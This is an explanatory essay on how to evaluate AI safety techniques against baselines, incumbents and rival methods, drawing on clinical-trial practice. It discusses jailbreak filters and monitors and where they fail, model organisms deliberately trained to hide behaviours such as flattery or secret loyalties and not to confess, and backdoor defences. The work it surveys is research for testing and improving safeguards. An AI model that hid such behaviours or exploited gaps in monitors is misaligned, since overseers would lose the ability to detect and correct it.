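# Whether evaluations of AI safety techniques need comparisons with rival methods and baselines

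## What an evaluation of a safety technique measures

A *safety technique* is any method meant to make an AI system's behaviour safer or to detect unsafe behaviour. Companies that build AI systems usually rely on several at once, and researchers keep proposing new ones. To test a technique, researchers typically run the same system with and without it and count how often something goes wrong each time. A fall in the count is evidence that the technique has an effect. It is weaker evidence that developers should adopt the technique, because they nearly always have other options, such as a competing technique, the one already in place, or a sentence added to the system's instructions. Whether an evaluation has to include those options depends on the claim it is meant to support. Medicine faced the same problem earlier with drugs.

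### Four kinds of technique

Most of the work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the techniques differ mainly in where they act.

Some techniques change the model itself through training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) addresses a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start voicing anti-human views in unrelated conversations. The remedy is to begin every training example with a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, for instance by telling the model that it is a malicious assistant, and to omit the instruction once the model is in use. The resulting model misbehaves much less. The paper's explanation is that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on its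 general character.

Filtering blocks text going into or coming out of a model without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built around Claude, Anthropic's language model. One classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. The filter is meant to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's own refusals.

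A monitor checks all the traffic and flags the part that deserves a closer look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute, screens every exchange using the internal numbers the model already computes as it answers. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which needs more compute and decides whether to refuse. Because it can refuse, this system is also partly a filter, so the boundary between monitors and filters is not sharp.

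Auditing means searching a finished model for flaws that nobody has yet reported. If an audit finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the model has no such flaws or the audit missed them. Researchers therefore test audits on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an early proposal from Anthropic, argued for building such models partly to see which techniques catch deception that is known to be there. Model organisms are now common testbeds, although Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that how easily researchers can read a model organism's internals depends strongly on how it was trained. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained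 them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model, with a different auditing tool each time, and wrote ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

### From behaviour to a failure rate

To test a safety technique, evaluators run the system on a set of cases, usually prompts, and a judge marks each response as unsafe or not. The judge may be a person, a crude keyword search, or another language model with a scoring sheet. The *failure rate* is the share of responses marked unsafe. When the cases are attacks, researchers call it the *attack success rate*. For an auditing tool, the natural measure is the share of audits that identify a deliberately planted flaw, so a higher number is better.

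A measured failure rate applies only to a particular *testbed*, meaning the combination of a model, a set of cases and a way of scoring. Sharma and colleagues ran two tests that show how much the rate can vary. On a sample of prompts from a contest in which people tried to break the filter, Claude with its ordinary safety training and no filter gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. On a later set of chemical-weapons attacks, a newer version of Claude, also with safety training and no filter, gave harmful answers 86% of the time. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers assembled the cases. Contestants had often reworded the forbidden questions into something nearly innocent, and even a version of Claude with no safety training produced harmful answers to only about 16% of those prompts. For the chemical-weapons set, the researchers removed every attack that failed against a model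 without safety training. They also used a different standard for what counted as harmful.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this in statistical terms. The observed rate estimates the probability of failure across some wider population of attacks, under some definition of failure. If nobody has specified the population and the definition, it is unclear what the rate estimates. Even a precise definition that anyone could measure perfectly may have nothing to do with safety. Their example is a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

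### Capability cost

A failure rate on its own is easy to game, even by accident, because a model that can no longer do anything will not do anything unsafe. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes experiments in removing a planted misbehaviour through further training. The paper notes that destroying the model would always bring the rate to 0%, so it counts a removal as a success only if the model kept most of its scores on tests of general knowledge, following instructions, and mathematics.

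*Capability cost* is the loss of general ability or usefulness that a technique causes. For a training method, tests like those three measure it. Tan and colleagues checked that their models still learned the narrow skill in the training data and did not get significantly worse at following instructions. For a filter, the cost is mostly refusals of harmless requests and extra computing. Without cost figures, two versions of the Claude filter would both look successful. The version that withstood the contest refused roughly 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any company to accept. A later version cut the success rate of the chemical-weapons attacks from 86% to under 5%, while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

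### An invented example

Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 300 of 500 test cases, a failure rate of 60%. Its developer applies technique A, repeats the test, and counts 100 failures, or 20%. These numbers are made up, but results of this form are typical.

A removed 200 of the 300 failures on these cases, as scored by this judge. The failure rate fell by 40 percentage points, or two thirds, to 20%. If nothing else changed between the two runs, applying A caused the fall. The developer still doesn't know how much capability the model lost, which part of A was responsible for the fall, or whether 20% is low enough for the product.

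Now suppose that technique B exists. On the same 500 cases, B might leave 50 failures, in which case choosing A means accepting twice as many, or it might leave 200, which makes A the much better choice. B might also be a two-line instruction that leaves 100 failures, the same as A, with no side effects. In all three situations A cuts the failure rate from 60% to 20%, so that result cannot help the developer tell them apart. The developer can rely on a published figure for B from another testbed only after checking that it applies, because the 60% starting rate is specific to the developer's own cases.

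### What to compare with

A *comparator* is whatever a technique is measured against in a test. The usual ones differ in how much they demand of the technique.

The *untreated model* is the same model without the technique, and a test that compares the technique only with that model is a *single-method evaluation*. The untreated model may already have had safety training. The unfiltered Claude in the chemical-weapons test had, so the fall from 86% to under 5% is what the filter adds to that training. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) makes the same point about patients on placebo, who in many trials also receive the standard therapy.

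An *untargeted control* is a similar intervention with nothing in it aimed at the problem, like a placebo. It tests whether any interference would have produced the effect. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo version of their training instruction. The working version told the model that it writes code and that its code often contains subtle errors. The placebo had nearly the same form and also talked about writing code, but left out the errors, and it did not stop the misbehaviour from spreading. So the effect depends on what the instruction describes, not just on adding text. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) uses the same kind of control to study harm. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful material and another, with identical settings, on correct medical advice. The placebo copy's score moved 7.5 points from the original's, which was within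 the noise, and the harmful copy ended 25.8 points below the placebo copy. If an untargeted control brought the invented model from 60% down to 45%, only 25 of A's 40 points would be due to anything specific to A.

A *simple baseline* is an easy, obvious method for the same job. Sharma and colleagues included three, each a general-purpose Claude model prompted to act as the filter. One prompt gave plain instructions, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one included 32 worked examples. The trained filter blocked more attacks than any of them, added fewer refusals, and cost less to run, partly because it ran on a smaller model. If a prompt had worked as well, the elaborate training would have been hard to justify.

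The *incumbent* is the technique already in use. For a developer already running a filter, a comparison with the untreated model is of little use, because nobody is proposing to switch the filter off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested a new design, which judges each answer together with the request that prompted it, against the previous generation of the filter. People trying to break the old filter found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Against the new design they found 2 in 226,000, a little under half the rate, though two is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The new design cost about 50% more to run. The filters also guarded different Claude models, which the researchers consider unimportant because they think the filter largely determines how well the whole system holds up.

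A *rival method* is another serious technique proposed for the same job. A *head-to-head comparison* tests two or more techniques on the same models and cases, with the same scoring. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with 13 set-ups for their auditing agent. With only ordinary chat, the agent named the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, in which a helper model writes many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%, and two related tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Simpler versions of the same three tools made no difference, and a tool that adjusts the model's internals to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. Testing only the best tool would have correctly shown that it beats ordinary chat, but not that two others came close.

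Easier comparisons remain useful even when an evaluation includes a more demanding one. If two techniques tie, both may be good or both may be useless, and running an untreated model through the same test is the simplest way to find out which.

### Ablation

In an *ablation*, the tester removes one part of a technique, or swaps it for something inert, to see what that part contributed. Sharma and colleagues built up their system one part at a time and tested it on the contest prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% with no safety training, 14% with it, 2% once they added a filter on requests, and 0.5% with a filter on answers as well. The request filter accounted for most of the drop in that sequence. But the answer filter was added last, when few attacks were still succeeding, so the figures don't show how well it would have done alone.

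An ablation of a technique compares it with a version of itself that has parts removed. Ablations are easy to confuse with comparisons between different methods, which often appear in the same results table. If the hypothetical technique A still reaches 20% with half its components removed, the developer has learned something useful about A but nothing about B.

### Absolute and relative claims

"Failures are below 1%" is an *absolute claim* because it gives a level under stated conditions without comparing it to an alternative. "A beats B" is a *relative claim*. So is "A lowers failures from 60% to 20%", which compares A with the untreated model. Either kind can be true without the other. If A fails 20% of the time and B fails 30%, A is better, but neither is good enough for a product that needs 1%. If both fail less than 1% of the time, the developer can choose the one that reduces capabilities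 less.

Absolute and relative claims also fail in different ways. When A and B are tested on the same cases, an unusually easy or hard set affects both, and some of the distortion may cancel. An absolute claim lacks this protection, as the 14% and 86% for unfiltered Claude seem to illustrate. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a relative claim can fail by imagining two jailbreak methods that succeed 65% and 40% of the time against one system. The first method succeeded more often in the attacks that were run, but calling it superior extends that result to attacks nobody ran and assumes that success rate is the right measure.

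Medicine distinguishes placebo trials from active-comparator trials because they answer different questions. When few treatments had been shown to work, researchers needed to know whether a drug had any effect. For conditions such as migraine, they used a placebo group to find out, because symptoms fluctuate and many patients improve on a dummy pill, as *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) explains. Once good treatments exist, doctors need to know which one to prescribe. That requires an active-comparator trial, in which the control group receives another real drug, because a placebo trial gives little useful information about which drug to choose, according to the FDA.

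A comparison can be valuable even when it finds no clear difference. McDonagh, Jonas and colleagues (2012) recount in *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project* that Oregon, facing high drug costs in its public health plan, commissioned a review of the five available proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The reviewers found no clear differences in benefit or harm, and the state put only the three cheapest on its preferred list.

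## Decide whether the claim needs a comparison with rivals

The comparisons an evaluation needs depend on the claim it is meant to support. "Technique A reduces jailbreaks" and "developers should switch to technique A" need different experiments, and it is easy to run the experiment for one claim and then publish the other. Most claims that researchers and companies make about a safety technique take one of five forms.

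| Claim | Least comparison that supports it |
|---|---|
| A has an effect | The untreated model on the same testbed |
| A meets an absolute bar | No rival, but cases that match the conditions where the bar applies |
| A beats the alternatives | A head-to-head comparison with the strongest alternatives, cheap ones included |
| A is no worse than a costlier method | A head-to-head comparison with that method, a margin fixed beforehand, and the untreated model |
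| A adds to what is already in use | The incumbent alone against the incumbent with A |

### An effect, a bar, or a win

To show that A has an effect, an evaluator checks that the gap between the treated and untreated models is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Evaluators usually do this with a *confidence interval*, the range of values for the true difference that the data leave plausible, normally at the 95% level. If the whole range lies above zero, A works on that testbed. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes an advantage of this design: a well-run trial that shows a difference can be interpreted without information from outside the trial, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about how other treatments perform.

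A claim that a system meets an absolute bar doesn't need a comparison with rivals either. Cunningham and colleagues reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for their final system after about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. A universal jailbreak here meant one method of attack that drew out answers to all eight forbidden questions at half the detail an unprotected model would give. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether the system meets that bar, and learning that a competitor's filter did worse wouldn't help answer that question. The weak point of an absolute claim is the choice of attackers. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier version, but experts outside the programme found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

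A claim that method A beats the alternatives needs a comparison with rivals, including ones that A's inventors did not think of. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, gives an example from his own work in a post on *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. He and his colleagues built a method called SHIFT to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it identified people's professions from short biographies. SHIFT located the parts of the network that seemed to track gender and switched them off. The researchers compared it with the only reasonable baseline they could think of, but Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training worked about as well. He concludes that a method has to beat the best existing baseline, even if its inventors don't know about it.

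Published figures for rival methods are rarely enough for a comparison, because small choices in scoring change them. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to the same six models and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. The average success rate was 22.7% with 5 attempts per request and 36.8% with 80. Two papers could therefore report quite different failure rates for identical models. Luo and Han tested 15 defences and 19 attacks under common rules and found that no single defence was best everywhere, so a claim of superiority also has to specify the attacks and models it covers.

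### What one technique's result implies about its rivals

Evaluating a technique alone still limits how much better an untested rival could be. A rival's failure rate on the same test can't fall below zero, so its advantage can't exceed the tested technique's own failure rate. If the technique leaves a 20% failure rate, no rival can be more than 20 percentage points better, and if it leaves 1%, no rival can be more than one point better. The result is much less informative about how far the technique outperforms its alternatives. A technique that leaves a 20% failure rate could be up to 80 points better than some alternative, but the result doesn't show whether such a poor alternative exists.

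The bound gives the largest improvement a head-to-head comparison could find, so it is an easy way to decide whether the comparison is worth running. It holds only for that test's cases and scoring, and a careful evaluator computes it from the upper end of the confidence interval for *a*. It does not limit how much cheaper a rival might be.

The ratio of the two failure rates has no upper bound. A rival that fails on 0.1% of dangerous requests fails a tenth as often as A at 1%, and one that fails on 0.001% fails a thousandth as often, though neither improves on A by more than one percentage point. Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on how many dangerous requests arrive and how bad each failure is. Over a million dangerous requests, 1% means 10,000 failures and 0.1% means 1,000. Serious vulnerabilities are an extreme case. Attackers found one in 198,000 queries against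 Anthropic's final system, a rate little more than a thousandth of a percentage point below the older filter's. But an attacker can reuse a vulnerability or pass it on, so the ratio of nearly four between the two rates is closer to what a developer cares about. A single event is weak evidence that this ratio is real.

### No worse than a costlier method

Many proposals offer savings, with protection that is supposed to be about as good. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which an AI's output could have serious real-world consequences, and compared them with monitors built from separate language models. On a measure that averages over every possible alarm threshold, the probes performed comparably to medium-sized monitors while using about a millionth of the computation. With the threshold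 set so that only 1% of harmless conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The researchers concluded that the probes suited a first screening stage, where a false alarm leads only to a second check. Whether a 12-point gap counts as "comparable" depends on how much loss a developer will accept, and that limit needs a basis.

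In a *non-inferiority* test, the evaluator first sets a *margin*, the largest loss of protection that would be acceptable in exchange for using fewer resources. The evaluator then estimates the failure rate of the method that uses fewer resources minus that of the other method. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this difference is below the margin, the method that uses fewer resources is non-inferior. The lower end doesn't matter, because it's fine if that method turns out better.

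In another invented example, the margin is 3 points, and the costly method fails in 100 of 500 cases (20%) while the cheap one fails in 105 of 500 (21%). If the two sets of cases are separate samples, the interval for the difference (cheap minus costly) runs from about −4 to +6 points. The difference is not significant, but this does not show that the methods are equivalent, because the cheap method could still be 6 points worse, twice the margin. With the same percentages on 5,000 cases each, the interval shrinks to between −0.6 and +2.6, and non-inferiority holds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, treats it as a common mistake to infer equivalence from a non-significant difference, since a test that is too small can also produce that result.

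A non-inferior method can still be worse than its rival. With 20,000 cases for each method, the interval in this example would run from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the cheap method would be non-inferior by the 3-point margin and also demonstrably worse. The FDA discusses the same outcome for drugs and cautions that a non-inferior drug need not be as effective as the one it was tested against, or even nearly as effective.

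The conclusion therefore depends on the margin. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks sponsors who claim a drug is about as good as another to fix the margin before the trial and justify it by how much loss would be acceptable for patients. If no trial of feasible size could rule out an important loss, the sponsor should say so rather than choose a margin the trial can meet. Expected advantages such as convenience do not justify a wider margin either.

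The EMA also warns against basing the acceptable loss on the size of the older drug's effect, and the warning applies to safety techniques too. A margin that preserved half of the Claude filter's drop from 86% to under 5% would accept a replacement that let through about 45% of the chemical-weapons attacks. Even a small margin can be too loose when failure rates are low. If the costly method fails in 1% of cases, a margin of 2 points would accept a cheap method that fails nearly three times as often.

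Some machine-learning researchers now work this way. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets a margin of 2 accuracy points in advance and uses it for every later comparison. It defines an *efficiency gain* as a non-inferior result that also uses less of at least one resource, such as computing time or human review, with a confidence interval for the saving that excludes zero. The paper reports that 2 points is the smallest margin its comparisons could show. This is uncomfortably close to what the EMA warns against, although the smallest margin a comparison can show may also be a practical one.

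Cunningham and colleagues made a claim of this type without setting a margin. They replaced their stronger filter with a two-stage system that cost less than a fifth as much to run, and wrote that the rate of serious vulnerabilities matched (five in 569,000 queries against two in 226,000). The rates are almost identical, but even if every query counted as an independent try, an exact 95% interval for their ratio would run from about 0.16 to about 10, so the cheaper system could be several times better or worse.

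A non-inferiority test also needs to include the untreated model, as does any comparison in which techniques tie. In medicine, an untreated third group raises an ethical problem because some patients would go without a drug known to work, so the EMA calls the three-group design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify. Running an unprotected copy of a model in a closed test does not raise this problem.

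### Adding to what is already in use

Developers usually stack techniques, so the practical question is often what a new one contributes on top of the old. Suppose a developer already runs technique A and can afford one more, either B or C. On the test where the untreated model fails in 60% of cases, the invented results are:

| | Alone | Together with A | Together with A, if effects were independent |
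|---|---|---|---|
| No second technique | 60% | 20% | |
| B | 25% | 18% | 8.3% |
| C | 40% | 6% | 13.3% |

For each candidate this is a *two-by-two design*, with four conditions: neither technique, one, the other, and both. The last column gives the predicted failure rate for the pair, assuming the candidate works equally well on the failures that A missed and on those it caught. A leaves a third of the original failures (20 out of 60) and B leaves five twelfths (25 out of 60), so together they would leave a third of five twelfths of 60%, which is 8.3%. The same calculation for C gives 13.3%. Multiplying shares is sensible here because subtracting percentage points would take 40 and then 35 from 60 and predict a failure rate below zero.

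When each is used alone, B has a lower failure rate than C, 25% against 40%. But adding B to A lowers the failure rate by only 2 points, while adding C lowers it by 14, so a developer who already runs A should add C. Out of 500 cases, A misses 100. B stops only 10 of those, because A already stops nearly everything B can stop. C stops fewer cases than B overall, but it stops 70 of the 100 that A misses.

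The claim that C adds to A needs only two of the four conditions, A alone and A with C. The other two are for questions that tend to come up next, such as whether A is still worth running once C is in place. It is, since C alone leaves 40%. The table leaves out B with C, which might be better still.

The general formula appears in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. If two safeguards judge the same inputs in parallel and let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the attacks, the share that gets past both is

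*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. In the invented example ρ is about 0.75 for A and B, and about −0.10 for A and C. When ρ is zero the formula reduces to multiplying the two failure rates, which would give 5% for A with B, not 8.3%. The two predictions differ because 200 of the 500 cases never made even the untreated model fail. Both techniques "succeed" on those cases, and that alone correlates their results.

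The same thing happens in real data. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model and attacked each one with prompts optimised against it. Some harmful behaviours are easier to elicit than others, and adjusting for that removed 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding pairs that included the one separate guard model. They also compared the full stack with estimates based on measuring each safeguard alone. In every comparison precise enough to judge, the stack let through more attacks than estimated. It also refused 83% of the harmless requests used to measure false refusals, compared with an estimate of 60%, so developers need to test a combination of safeguards together to know how it performs.

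*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested two techniques for keeping openly released models from having knowledge useful for biological weapons, even after someone tampers with them. Data filtering removes the relevant documents before the model's initial training. Circuit breaking retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. In something close to a full two-by-two design, the researchers compared an untreated model, each technique alone, and both together. They used multiple-choice biology questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

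Which technique worked better depended on the attack. Filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text withheld from them, while even harmless further training quickly undid circuit breaking. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer, and the circuit-broken ones mostly failed to. Together, the techniques protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. An evaluator who had tried only further training would have concluded that circuit breaking added little to filtering. An attack that combined further training with the passage defeated every model, including those that used both techniques.

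Techniques that work in different ways are more likely to complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of detectors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people attacking the system, with every detector set to refuse the same share of ordinary chats. Pairing a probe with a small language-model classifier cut attack success far more than pairing two such classifiers. The probe and classifier scores were also less correlated, probably because the probe uses the model's internal activations and the classifiers use text. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates every pair's results, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a monitor to their probe improved results even though the monitor did worse than the probe on its own.

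Adding a technique can also weaken an earlier one. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) applied defences to a model in sequence, each aimed at a different risk. In one pair, the second defence cut its own risk score from 0.70 to 0.06, but the score for the first defence's target rose from 0.467 to 0.510. On another model from the same family, the same pair lowered the score for the first defence's target from 0.53 to 0.41. General ability mostly stayed within a few points, so a broad collapse in ability does not explain the damage. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, analysed how far seven alignment techniques share seven ways of failing. They pointed out that if all the techniques failed under the same conditions, stacking them would add no protection.

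### Very large effects

Some results look too big to need a careful comparison. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) examines when doctors may trust such a result without a randomised trial. One of its examples is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blows into the child's mouth while somebody holds the clear nostril shut, and the bead pops out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed there for 720 ten-second periods without treatment. Counting half a cure for the untreated time, to avoid dividing by zero, makes the rate of removal 1,440 times higher with the treatment.

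One proposal is to trust a treatment's effect without a randomised trial if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time and the rate of the outcome changes by a factor of more than about ten. Hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can easily double a rate, but they can hardly change it tenfold. With hormone replacement therapy, an apparent effect of about a factor of two misled doctors badly.

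This exception covers the claim that a treatment has an effect. In another example from Glasziou and colleagues, the share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% to 5% after an operation for acid reflux. They write that the operation obviously works, but that randomised trials are needed to tell whether it works better than drugs or other operations. Similarly, the fall from 86% to under 5% with the Claude filter, a factor of more than 17, is enough to show that the filter has an effect, even without a comparison with rivals. The comparison with prompted filters settled the separate question of whether it works better than they do.

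A large effect weakens the case for a comparison with rivals in one respect, because if a technique leaves a 5% failure rate, a rival can improve on it by at most 5 percentage points. If the technique is also cheap and a few points don't matter for the product, a developer can reasonably skip the comparison.

The researcher Fabien Roger argued, in a comment on Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), that only large effects matter for now in auditing, because a given tool usually finds the flaw in a model organism either nearly every time or hardly ever. He is therefore much less interested in raising an auditor's success rate from 50% to 60% than in a tool that obviously helps a great deal. Marks replied that he took intermediate scores more seriously, though he was not sure the disagreement mattered. Roger's position reduces the need for precise measurement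 more than the need for comparison with rivals. He wants model organisms on which existing methods score about 0%, and finding those requires running the existing methods.

### Ideas too new to score

Marks argues more broadly for measurable comparison. Researchers in some parts of machine learning agree on a measure of progress. People who design model architectures, for instance, try to lower a model's error in predicting text for a given training budget. Alignment research has no such measure, and Marks lists the resulting problems. New researchers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell which lines of research are succeeding, so the field defers to a few prominent people, who disagree with each other. Researchers judge whether a project succeeded mainly by how well others receive the paper.

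Marks's example is a family of techniques that disturb a model's internal activity to make it reveal behaviour it would otherwise hide. Each group that invented one tested it with its own evaluation, which makes the techniques hard to compare. Marks proposes giving each technique as a tool to the same AI auditing agent, running the agent on a standard set of testbeds, and measuring how much more often it succeeds with the tool.

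The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly. He thinks great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones, and he considers "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to list beforehand the problems it should solve, and that working out which open questions evolution or special relativity would settle was about as hard as inventing the theories. He also thinks a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people, and he wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else rather than optimise a proxy somebody else designed.

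Marks answered that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. The physicists of 1945 did this by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible. Marks is happy for researchers to choose the problem after they have the insight, since they may not know which one to pick before then. He agreed that a bad measure is worse than none, but Ngo had not explained what was wrong with the measure Marks had proposed, the success rate of an auditing agent.

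I find them closer than the opening exchange suggests, and 

the remaining dispute is mostly about timing and about who picks the measure. Ngo's examples show that nobody can always fix the right test in advance. They don't show that a new concept never has to outperform an old one. His own standard for science is the ability to make powerful, novel predictions, and part of what makes a prediction powerful is that existing theories failed to make it. So his objection is a good reason not to force every new idea through a standard benchmark, but it gives no cover to someone who claims that a tool built on the idea beats the other tools.

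Ngo's worry about bad measures is harder to dismiss. Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly agreed with the post, feared that the testbeds would differ too much from the cases of misalignment that concern him most. Current models are unreliable at concealing secret aims, so simply probing their behaviour exposes a lot, and he does not expect that to work in the cases he worries about. A ranking of tools on today's testbeds might not hold for those systems. Good testbeds also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that one model organism had taken 8 to 12 months of a person's work, although he thought he could now build a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

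Early exploratory work usually doesn't need a comparison yet, because the researcher has made no claim about rival methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a proposal for research into the inner workings of models, recommends setting a time limit on curiosity-driven projects and then checking the result on a concrete task, such as working out the hidden goal of a model organism.

Skipping that check for too long can mislead researchers. In his earlier post, Marks gives the example of saliency maps, which are supposed to show which parts of an image a network relied on to classify it. The maps looked convincing, picking out a bird's eye, beak and outline. Then, in 2018, researchers applied the technique to an untrained network with random settings, and the maps looked just as good. The technique seemed to do little more than find edges, which a far simpler program can do.

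## Choose what to compare against

An evaluation can only show that a technique beats the methods it was tested against, so the choice of methods partly determines the result. The technique's inventor usually makes that choice. Even an honest inventor can choose poorly, because the easiest rivals to run are often old ones with tidy code that earlier papers also used.

### What researchers usually pick

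The most complete count comes from research on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers evaluate defences against backdoors, covering 183 papers, almost all from nine leading conferences in security and AI.

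Most of those papers compared the new defence with five or six rivals, and a few compared it with none. The rivals were old. The newest of the five most used dates from 2021, and the third most used, Fine-Pruning, dates from 2018. By the survey's yearly counts, 159 of the 181 conference papers appeared in 2022 or later, after all five of those rivals.

An old rival is useful if every paper runs the same one, because readers can then relate the papers to each other. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend a mix of established and recent defences. They value variety over number, since testing against six rivals that all work the same way shows little more than testing against one. They also found that the papers they examined rarely gave the figures needed to judge fairly a rival that needs little compute. About 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and fewer than half reported how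 accurate the model remained on ordinary inputs.

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 of the defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments that took over 170 days of computing. They used five attacks, four network designs and three collections of images. On the largest collection, ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs, only the defence Metasift worked across all four designs. It kept attack success at or below about 1% while the model classified roughly 66% to 80% of ordinary images correctly. The other defences failed to stop attacks, made the model much less accurate, or did not finish in time.

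On a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, the ranking nearly reversed. Models treated with Metasift classified only about 12% of ordinary images correctly, even without an attack. Two other defences, NAD and PDB, kept accuracy between 60% and 72% and offered the best balance of accuracy and protection. But PDB failed completely on ImageNet-1K. The strongest rival therefore depends on the dataset, and a researcher who compared a new defence with Metasift only on CIFAR-100 would have beaten it easily.

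The researchers ran every defence at its default settings, and they think this probably understated how well several of them can perform. The results therefore apply only to those settings, and some defences might do better on ImageNet-1K after tuning.

Companies sometimes leave out a more basic comparison, between the same model with and without its safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed what AI companies had published about models released up to early 2025. Most had reported tests of dangerous abilities only from before they added safeguards or only from after. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic gave results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but not for the finished models, while Google gave results only for the finished Gemini 1.5 models. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

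Nobody outside the company can work out what a model's safeguards contributed unless results are reported both with and without them. Bowen and colleagues showed why this matters with a small test of four models. They first asked multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, mild enough that the models would answer, and then reworded them into the sort of request an attacker might make. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70% to 75% of the questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the questions right, so an attacker who got past its refusals would gain less. The researchers used the multiple-choice questions as a stand-in because they had no access to models without safeguards. Companies do have that access, and Anthropic's paper on its classifier filter, from the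 same year, gives results both with and without the filter.

### Three papers on language models

The re-run of backdoor defences used image classifiers. Three recent papers on training language models to refuse dangerous requests are closer to what a developer would read today, though they are too few to represent the whole field.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The modified method treats the model's reasoning and its final reply separately and puts more weight on whichever is more harmful. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Its safety reward needs only a label marking each prompt as harmful or harmless. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains small models,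 of the kind that run on phones, to reason about safety only when a request looks like a jailbreak.

| | Hu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival methods | Ordinary DPO, several fine-tuning recipes, three published techniques | Plain refusal training, circuit breaking, SCoT | Plain refusal training, deliberative alignment |
| Newest rival technique | February 2025, a year earlier | January 2025, six months earlier | December 2024, eleven months earlier |
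| Cost | Argued in words | Training steps for their own method | Length of answers for every method |
| Tuning | Several settings tried for their own method | Best saved version of their own method, standard settings for rivals | Same starting prompts for all methods |
| Who ran the rivals | The authors trained the simpler ones | The authors, using the rivals' official code | The authors |
| A prompt as a baseline | No | No | No |

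The rival methods are much newer than those in the backdoor papers. SCoT and deliberative alignment, which train a model to reason about safety before it answers, were both less than a year old when the papers that used them appeared. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues also tested, dates from 2024.

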